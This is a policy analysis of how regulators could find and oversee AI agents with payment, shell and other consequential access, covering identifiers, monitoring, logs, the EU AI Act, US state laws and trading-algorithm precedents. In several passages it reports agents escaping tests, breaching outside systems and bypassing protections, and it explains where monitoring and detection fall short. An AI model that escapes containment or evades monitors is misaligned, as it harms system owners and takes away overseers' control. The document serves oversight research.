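Later papers have addressed what an identifier should identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares AI systems to aircraft, where an ID identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. It proposes an ID for each instance of a system, even a single chat session, and argues that IDs are most warranted when a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people. Those uses overlap heavily with consequential access, so a law could require both identifiers and notices for many of the same agents.

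A regulator would need more than the name of the model to tell which systems have which tools. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers identifying agents by model hash, a fingerprint computed from a model's weights. Agents built from the same release have the same hash, so it can group agents by model but can't tell apart the agents within a group. The wholesaler's three systems would all share one hash, including System A, which has no tools. The paper's preferred identifiers are those that cryptographic software generates, because they are unique and don't depend on a central provider. But if anyone can generate one, a regulator still needs another way to connect it to a company that is accountable for the agent.

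The second measure is real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's activity as it happens. Chan and colleagues think it suits clear rules, such as limits on tools or spending. It could also flag signs of growing influence, such as a large transaction or an unusual number of sub-agents, and pause the agent until the deployer confirms that the user approved. They compare this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. The same software could detect connections to tools, for example by flagging the first time a payment tool appears in a customer's requests.

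Monitoring can also cover several agents together. Thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at once could overload a bank, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. A company would need identifiers to know which agents were involved, and it would see only those that used its own service.

The third measure is activity logs, which both the deployer and the tool provider can keep. The wholesaler's log would show how the payment tool fitted into the rest of System C's work, while the payment company's would show what the tool did to the account. Chan and colleagues would let the level of detail rise with the risk. They would also keep some logs long after an agent has stopped running, because harm can appear late, and combine the logs of two agents if one carries on the other's work.

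Chan and colleagues call for more research on whether these measures are feasible and how to limit the damage they could do, not for governments to impose them immediately. The evidence has changed little since. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that frameworks for identifying agents were at an early stage, and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale. Cost, integration with older systems and tampering were unresolved problems.

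### What developers disclose now

Staufer and colleagues give the best picture of current practice among well-known products. They recorded 45 details about each of 30 agents from information public at the end of 2025, and asked the developers for corrections.

For 21 of the agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI system. Seven developers published the stable labels and internet addresses that a website would need to recognise their agent. Six agents instead used labels like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like ordinary human visitors. The product Browser Use was marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

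Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. That is much stronger evidence than a label, which any program can copy, and it shows that a large company can identify its agent to every website it visits. The signature doesn't show what other tools the agent can use.

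Some developers object to identifying their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because its Comet browser agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity has defended ignoring websites' instructions to automated visitors by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user. This argument has some force when an agent reads a public page, but much less when it makes a payment, because the bank has to know who authorised what.

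Developers also disclosed little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. Users often can't see much of what the agents do, either. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit. A deployer using one of those 12 would struggle to comply with a duty to keep logs.

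These figures cover only what companies publish, so some of the safeguards counted as missing may exist. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, so even a more thorough version wouldn't include System C.

The study found one problem that better disclosure by developers wouldn't solve. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a kit that customers use to set up their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Neither has a full view of the finished agent, so a regulator would have to question both.

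### Standards work in the United States

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards, with research on security and identity as one of three priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST also published a draft concept paper that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project it describes would look for ways to trace an action to the agent that took it, and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

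About 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST then argued in an August post that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to its operator's identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's identity should be distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter.

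A company that followed these principles would be much easier to inspect. System C would log in to each of the 14 servers and the payment company under its own identity, and an auditor could list its connections by searching for that identity. But the principles are guidance and don't require anyone to send the list to a government body. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't satisfy all the principles, and it has not yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples.

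Work on identifying consumer agents is further behind. NIST says that a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from the customer, especially if the customer has given it a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that link agents to their users. A regulator would need, at a minimum, to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish who delegated what. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo described these as the first goals at Authenticate 2026, a FIDO conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

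Compatibility is another obstacle. Dey and Viradecha say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proprietary agent identity systems, and that nobody has settled how an agent created on one platform could prove its identity on another. If the wholesaler moved System C to a different cloud, its record might not transfer.

### Who could find System C?

Suppose first that System C runs on a hosted model, so every step goes through the model developer's computers. The developer receives the tool list, the commands and their results. If the agent found a customer-database password on one of the servers, the password would probably appear in those results. The developer would then have evidence of the agent's wider access before the wholesaler knew about it. However, the developer might not check the data and may have promised not to keep it.

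Now suppose one of the wholesaler's administrators builds the same agent on a home computer with an open-weight model and gives it the administrator's own logins. The model's developer might have a record of the download but would receive nothing afterwards. No cloud host would be involved unless the wholesaler rented its servers from one. The wholesaler would see only what looked like an administrator working at odd hours.

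| Who might notice | Hosted model | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tools, commands and results in each request | At most, a download |
| Cloud host | Activity on any servers the wholesaler rents | The same servers, but not the model |
| Payment company | Every payment; the agent too, if it has its own credentials | Every payment, under the administrator's name |
| Public directories | A download, if the agent uses a public tool | The same |
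| Wholesaler | Its own log of the agent's actions | Logins by an administrator |

The payment company appears in both columns with nearly the same evidence, because money must pass through another company's system whichever model the agent uses. Shell commands, by contrast, can run entirely on the wholesaler's own servers if it has them, and with an open-weight model no outsider would see the commands. Regulators therefore have a much better chance of finding unreported agents that make payments, send email or use other companies' services than agents that work entirely on their owners' machines.

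The payment company could try to detect the home-built agent from its behaviour, such as payments at all hours. That would produce many false alarms. Imagine that agents run 2,000 of a payment company's 100,000 business accounts, and that detection software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other accounts:

correct flags = 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800

false flags = 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged accounts (about 27%) would belong to agents. Many of the rest might use ordinary scheduled-payment software. These figures are invented, but any detector faces the same problem while agents are rare. Agents that imitate people will make it worse. Behaviour can suggest which accounts to ask about, but it isn't strong enough evidence for a fine.

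### Audits, penalties and whistleblowers

An auditor who asks a company for a list of its agents will learn only about those the company knows of and chooses to disclose, so it would be better to start with credentials. For a wholesaler, the auditor could ask its payment company for every credential linked to the account, then ask the wholesaler which person or program uses each one. The same check on the wholesaler's servers could turn up logins that nobody can explain. It would also reveal an agent built in-house if an administrator had created a separate login for it, but not if the agent used the administrator's password.

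If the regulator relied only on random audits, it would need very large fines. A company that considers only money will file a notice if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the cost of filing. If the notice costs the wholesaler $2,000 in staff time and the regulator audits 1% of companies a year, the fine has to exceed $200,000, even if audits always detect a missing notice. If the payment company's records raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $4,000 would be enough. Agencies are often reluctant to impose huge fines on ordinary businesses, so better detection would probably improve compliance more than a higher maximum penalty.

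That calculation also depends on the wholesaler knowing it should file. Many companies won't know, particularly if an employee connected the agent without asking. A regulator could let a company correct its first omission without a fine and penalize only those that conceal a connection or ignore a warning.

Employees can reveal connections that no outside company sees. Someone at the wholesaler issued the payment credentials, and someone else installed the shell. A statute could give employees a confidential way to report an undeclared agent and protect them from dismissal if they do. This would be especially useful for agents that run on a company's own hardware, because its staff may be the only people who know about them.

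It wouldn't help when employees notice a problem and let the agents carry on, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach. It also wouldn't help with the administrator's agent if the only person who knows about it is the one breaking the rule.

### Duties on banks and other tool providers

Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could also enforce rules on agents, since these providers can see an agent's actions whichever model it uses. A bank, for example, might refuse an agent that lacks an identifier from a trusted deployer. Warner's draft bill would similarly let large consumer platforms turn away agents from unregistered providers.

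A lighter duty would require a payment company to offer separate credentials for agents and to ask business customers whether software will make payments without a person's approval. If the wholesaler said yes, the company would ask for System C's registration number. It could then give the regulator a list of agent credentials with no number attached. The company wouldn't have to guess who was an agent or read anything beyond its own records. A customer could still lie, but a false statement to a payment company would be easier to prove than a failure to file a form.

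The duty would be harder to apply elsewhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service that deals only with agents could require an ID before every interaction, but that this would be more difficult for a service that also deals with people and ordinary software. Conventional programs don't have IDs, and extending the system to all software may be infeasible. An email company, for example, would have to distinguish System B from a newsletter program and from a person who types quickly.

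If the rules are too strict, people will get around them by sharing their own passwords with agents, as many already do. NIST argues that the secure option must also be the easy one. A bank that issued agent credentials in two minutes would probably learn about more agents than one that required a certificate and a week's notice.

Chan and colleagues worry most about the power this kind of enforcement gives to a few companies. If banks and email services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel strong pressure to use those deployers, whatever their prices or privacy practices. A certified deployer might keep excessive logs at a government's request, or fail to serve someone who needs an agent in a less common language. Small firms and people who run open-weight models for good reasons, such as keeping their data at home, could lose access to ordinary services.

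They suggest several ways to reduce the harm. Free, open-source software could let anyone add an identifier to an agent, with an independent body to certify it. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections common. Governments could require identifiers only for high-risk tools, or only from businesses above a certain size. Or tool providers could accept agents without identifiers, and courts could consider the missing identifier when deciding whether the user was liable for damage.

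The last option, the liability rule, would suit open-weight agents best because it doesn't exclude anyone. But it would help a regulator less in finding them, since a missing identifier would matter only after something had gone wrong. Refusing agents without an identifier seems justified for large payments, because banks already have to verify their customers and transfers are hard to recover. The liability rule would be enough for reading websites or sending a few emails.

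*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. A criminal who learned that an identifier belonged to a purchasing agent with a $10,000 weekly limit would know where to send a fake invoice. The supplier needs to know that System C is an agent and that the wholesaler is responsible for it, but doesn't need the agent's card, which lists its tools and limits.

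Chan and colleagues would also limit what governments can see, because governments could misuse the records for surveillance. They distinguish between totals, records with the names removed, and records that identify people, and would give each party only the detail it needs. A regulator might receive monthly totals from every payment company, such as the number of agent credentials and the amount of money moved with them. It could ask for the names behind unregistered credentials to send reminders. It would have to show an independent adjudicator why it needed to see System C's individual payments.

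## What do existing laws already require?

If the wholesaler switched on System C in December 2026, it would probably not have to notify an AI regulator in the EU, California or New York. All three have laws that require some AI companies to report to the government, but those duties depend mainly on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the system's purpose. The EU's AI Act comes closest to an access-based rule because officials can consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to apply stricter rules. But the stricter rules apply to the company that trained the model, and the wholesaler could connect a payment account and a code shell without triggering them.

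Data protection law applies to any software that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. In the EU, it could require the wholesaler to report an accident within three days.

### Which models does the EU regulate most strictly?

The AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that people build on them. The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market or to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add a model that it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert.

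The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model. Several concern size, such as the number of parameters or business users, but one covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer for companies, says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the amount that triggers the presumption, and still come under the strictest rules because the model works well on its own with a browser and a shell.

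The criterion is of limited use for finding consequential access because the Commission would be judging a model that thousands of customers use, and one customer's decision to connect it to a shell wouldn't change the result. A developer also can't easily predict how officials would weigh autonomy against the number of users, whereas it can add up its training compute.

At this stage, the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before anyone has used the model, which is early enough to be useful, but the duty depends only on compute.

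### What model developers must do about tools

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The Code treats access as a source of risk. Its list of "model affordances" includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Sharkey and colleagues use "affordances" in a similar way. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must test the model both on single questions and as part of an agent that uses tools over many steps. If the risk is unacceptable,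 they must restrict or withhold the model until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

Before release, a developer that has signed the Code also sends a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Suppose the developer of System C's model found in testing that it often searches servers for stored passwords. That finding belongs in the report, and a regulator would learn something important from it about every agent built on the model. But the report wouldn't show that the wholesaler had left two passwords within the agent's reach.

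Gardhouse and colleagues argue that someone has to continue the assessment after an agent goes into use, because its risks also depend on its tools and surroundings. For System C, that would be the wholesaler or its agent builder, and these rules don't apply to either.

### Incident reports in the EU

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI learned on 19–20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a five-day deadline would have fallen around 25 July.

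Companies have followed this duty unevenly. The Commission said OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

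Virkkunen said one reason for the gaps is that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

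Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model developers and to restrict, withdraw or recall their models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. An open letter that Uuk describes objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

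Lawyers also disagree about whether these powers apply to a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run and last until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Both points can be right, since the Commission may be entitled to ask how a developer controls a model in its laboratory even if ordering the developer to withdraw a model it has never sold would have no effect.

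Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a weakness even when a model is on sale, because the company can say it has fixed the fault or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the company solves the problem. Such an order would regulate access directly and would be more useful than a recall when an agent escapes during tests.

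### When an agent is high-risk

Only the rules for systems could apply to the wholesaler, and the strictest of these are limited to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and controlling safety in critical infrastructure.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that maintains computer systems is high-risk if it works on critical infrastructure, and an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. System C does both kinds of work, but it doesn't work on critical infrastructure or assess creditworthiness, so it would not be high-risk. An electricity supplier that used the same agent as a safety component of its network would have to meet the full set of requirements for high-risk systems.

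System A could be high-risk although it has no tools. If the personnel department uses it to summarise job applications, it is helping with recruitment, which is on the list. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, and the wholesaler might argue that summarising applications for a manager to decide on is one of them. But according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. The wholesaler's claim to the exemption would be reasonable if System A only shortened each application, but weak if it added a sentence on how well the applicant suited the job.

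An agent with many possible uses is harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would make it harder for the seller of a general-purpose office agent to avoid the rules by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service while advertising the agent's ability to read CVs.

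A customer can also take on the provider's duties. If the wholesaler bought System A as a contract summariser and then turned it into a recruitment tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to help by supplying technical documents, describing known limitations and giving access for tests. This partly addresses the split in knowledge between a system's maker and its customer. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk purpose, and a cautious provider will probably say so in every contract.

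The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. For most of the listed uses, the provider must also register the system in an EU database before release. The database would list systems based on their use, such as sorting CVs or scoring borrowers, regardless of what tools they have.

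From 2 December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems must also notify the national authority. They must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, update the assessment when relevant elements change and send the authority the results. Uuk says the Commission published a draft template in November. The duty to update is the closest existing parallel to a notice of changed access. However, it covers mainly public bodies and a few private users such as lenders, so an ordinary employer like the wholesaler wouldn't have to file an assessment for System A.

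### Oversight and limited permissions

A high-risk system's autonomy affects what its provider must do, although autonomy doesn't make a system high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and stop it.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, checking an agent's log afterwards may be enough for actions that someone can undo. For payments, emails to outsiders or changes to a live database, the provider may need to build in a confirmation step if its risk assessment shows that the danger would otherwise be unacceptable. The Act doesn't require prior approval of every action. The paper also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that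 nobody in that position could have prevented.

The paper derives a duty of minimum permissions from Article 15, which deals with security. Under this interpretation, if a model shouldn't delete files, its connection to the file system should not offer deletion, because telling the model not to delete them isn't enough. Article 15 itself contains only a general requirement, and the technical standards that would make the duty explicit were unfinished when the paper appeared in April 2026.

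A separate rule also protects people outside the company. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who interacts with an AI system in the EU must be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* applies the same reasoning to people who receive an agent's emails. If System B began sending messages without an employee's review, the wholesaler would be wise to label them as coming from an AI system. So a change in access can already create a duty to inform the recipient, though not a regulator.

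### Dates after the Omnibus

The EU postponed some of these rules in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, left the AI Act with the following timetable, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026):

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as manipulation and social scoring |
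| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; duties to disclose AI interactions and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices and lifts |

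Legislators delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and some national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Many agents could stay exempt for longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the wholesaler started using System A for recruitment in 2027 and never changed it, the high-risk rules might never apply to it. It isn't clear whether adding a tool would count as a significant design change. A new login or a higher spending limit would be even harder to classify as one, although either could make an agent far more dangerous.

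### Do rules written before agents still work?

Two analyses from 2026 find gaps in how the AI Act deals with agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, summarise the longer paper they wrote with Kolt. They accept that the Act covers agents in principle but find problems with performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

The Act requires high-risk systems to perform accurately, which is hard to assess when there is no agreed right answer. For example, reasonable people will disagree about how an agent that allocates housing assistance should balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Act places most duties to address misuse on the model developer. The company that turns the model into an agent has only general security duties, and the attacks that the Act names don't include instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

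Gardhouse and Oueslati's criticism of Article 14 matters most for consequential access. The Act requires a stop button or something similar, but stopping a system doesn't always make things safe. An administrator could press the button when System C was halfway through moving the customer database. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that control of agents depends at least as much on automatic logging and software that detects unusual behaviour as on an attentive person. OpenAI's experience supports them, since its staff saw the warnings and let the test continue.

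*AI Agents Under EU Law*, whose contributors work mainly on standards and compliance, expresses more confidence that companies can apply the Act as it stands. It advises providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That list would already include most of what the specimen notice for System C contains. But the paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace.

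The Commission considers its existing rules sufficient. In its answer on agents, it says that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents. In September 2026, when reporters asked about Anthropic's call to slow AI development, a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. But in the answer on agents, the Commission also describes its views as "only preliminary at this stage" and mentions a plan to pay for outside help in testing agents' safety.

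The Commission is right that agents aren't exempt, and its critics mostly agree. They doubt that the duties suit agents, and new guidance could address much of that complaint without a new law. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards to explain how people should oversee an autonomous agent, and the AI Office to say what developers must do about agents that cause harm only when they interact. Guidance couldn't bring System C under the high-risk rules, because its work isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Only legislators or a formal amendment of the list could change that.

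In November the Commission proposed consumer rules that would let people choose which purchases an AI agent must ask them to confirm, as William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains.

### State and federal law in the United States

California and New York regulate the largest model developers. CNA says that California's law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

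California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest companies must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models they haven't released.

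The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The only other incidents are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. Companies don't have to report deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was such an evaluation.

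New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. These developers had to start registering in November 2026, but the register identifies only the companies and doesn't list their customers' agents. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report access or install guardrails.

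Older laws cover a wider range of ordinary businesses. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people, and sometimes a regulator, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about safety. If System C's builder had promised that the agent always asks before paying, and the agent paid without asking, the FTC could act against the builder even without a law on AI.

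Courts have also begun to decide who is responsible for an agent's access to other people's systems. After Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet shopping agent, a federal appeals court held in 2026 that, under the main US computer hacking law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. William Fry notes that the court ruled on the evidence before it, in a dispute over a preliminary order. If other courts follow this reasoning, the wholesaler would be responsible for access to the websites it directs System C to use, which fits a duty on deployers better than one on model developers.

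### What System C's owner would have to report

The wholesaler's duties depend more on what happens than on what the agent can do. The table assumes that the wholesaler has customers in each place and that its database includes the names and contact details of people who work for them.

| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C starts work with its shell and payment account | No notice | No notice | No notice |
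| An administrator raises the approval limit from $500 to $2,000 | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| System C deletes the customer database | Data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| System C sends the database to an outsider | As above; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | People affected, if the data is of a protected kind; sometimes a regulator | The same as California |
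| System C pays a fraudulent supplier | No notice to an AI regulator | No notice to an AI regulator | No notice to an AI regulator |

The agent builder would be in the same position as the wholesaler under the AI laws, unless the builder had also trained the model. The model developer would have its own duties, but a deleted database at one wholesaler is far below the level of harm in California's law and probably doesn't meet the EU's definition of a serious incident.

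The EU and US entries for deletion differ because EU data protection law counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, while the US state laws deal with exposure. Even the EU duty to report might not apply if the wholesaler restored the database from a good backup the same afternoon, because the people listed in it would hardly be at risk.

In a data protection notice, a company would tell the authority what data was involved, how many people it concerned and what the company was doing about it. The notice wouldn't necessarily show that an AI agent had caused the loss or which credentials the agent had used. The authority could ask for those details, but by then it would be investigating damage that had already happened.

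### Data protection in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, so its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been looking into AI agents. In October 2026 the ICO said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. Some of these agents had reportedly bypassed protections and entered outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

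The ICO also asked companies and experts for evidence on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) says the answers will inform a statutory code of practice. William Malcolm of the ICO expects guidance in spring 2027 (*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026). He acknowledges that agents raise new questions, for instance because their permissions to access data keep changing. He also says companies must be able to demonstrate compliance on an ongoing basis, which is difficult if they don't know what their agents can reach.

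British law already limits an agent's access to personal data. According to NAVEX, a compliance company, the ICO's view is that an organisation needs a justifiable reason for an agent to access and use personal information. System C maintains servers and buys packing supplies, and neither job requires it to read customers' details. The two stored passwords that open the database would therefore be a compliance problem even before the agent did anything wrong. EU law contains the same principles. The wholesaler already has a duty to limit its agent's credentials for personal data, though nobody checks unless there is a complaint or an accident. The duty doesn't extend to the payment account or to servers that hold no personal data.

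In Britain, the ICO and its partner regulators have written to ministers to urge that companies approach them before launching consumer agents. That would work like an informal notification, at least for companies that want to cooperate.

### Singapore and China

Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI deals with access more directly than any of these laws. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions and to decide where people must stay involved. If the wholesaler followed it, System C would have most of the guardrails that an access-based law might require. But the framework is only guidance, so the wholesaler could legally ignore it and wouldn't have to file anything.

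China has had a compulsory register of algorithms since 2022. Companies must file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The government later extended the filing duty to generative AI offered to the public. A popular chatbot with no tools would have to be registered, but System C, which works only inside the wholesaler's business, probably wouldn't.

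## How have notification and safeguard duties worked for trading algorithms and automated vehicles?

System C can spend $10,000 a week on packing supplies in the EU without anyone telling an AI regulator. An investment firm there that let a far simpler program buy $10,000 of shares on an exchange would have to notify a financial regulator, test the program and be able to cancel its orders at once. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of cars that were partly or fully driving themselves, and more kinds of crash when the system does all the driving. Both sets of duties depend on what an automated system is allowed to do, so they are the best available guide to how access-based rules might work.

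### Trading algorithms in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets, covers any program that decides details such as when to place an order, or how to manage it afterwards, with limited or no human involvement. It excludes programs that only pass orders to an exchange or process completed trades. *Algorithmic trading*, a guide to the rules, notes that even a relatively simple program counts. Coverage therefore depends on a program's market access and autonomy, regardless of its sophistication.

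Article 17, in the part of the law titled *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify the regulator in its home country and the regulator of any exchange where it does so as a member. The home regulator can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, either regularly or when needed. In the notice, the firm reports only that it trades by algorithm, not how many algorithms it uses.

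An AI regulator could copy this to avoid receiving more notices than it can handle. The wholesaler would report that it runs agents with consequential access, and keep the specimen form for System C ready in case the regulator asked for it. The regulator would have much less to read, but no list of agents to consult in an emergency.

Even a short notice can be awkward to file, because a firm that trades in several countries may have to follow more than one authority's procedure. The *MiFID II* page of FIA, a futures industry trade association, lists the procedures of 17 national authorities.

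The safeguard duties are more detailed than the notification duty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm to review its trading systems and algorithms every year and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, must check the report, senior management must approve it, and the firm must correct any faults. The review includes stress tests and, according to the preamble, also covers algorithms that the firm bought or developed with someone else.

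The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, confirms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms remain fully responsible for outsourced algorithms. The briefing also calls for stress tests and documentation whenever a firm materially changes a strategy. Under a similar AI rule, the wholesaler would still be responsible if its agent builder left System C's limits untested.

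Firms also need a kill function. ESMA said in 2017 that a firm must be able to withdraw any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, from any or all exchanges, though it doesn't need a single button for this. System C's equivalent would be a way to cancel every pending payment and supply order. Its shell commands have no real equivalent, because once a command has deleted a file, there is nothing pending to cancel.

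### Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010 to regulate brokers' access to stock exchanges. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers with direct access to a market must set up, document and maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks, including controls that stop orders above a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

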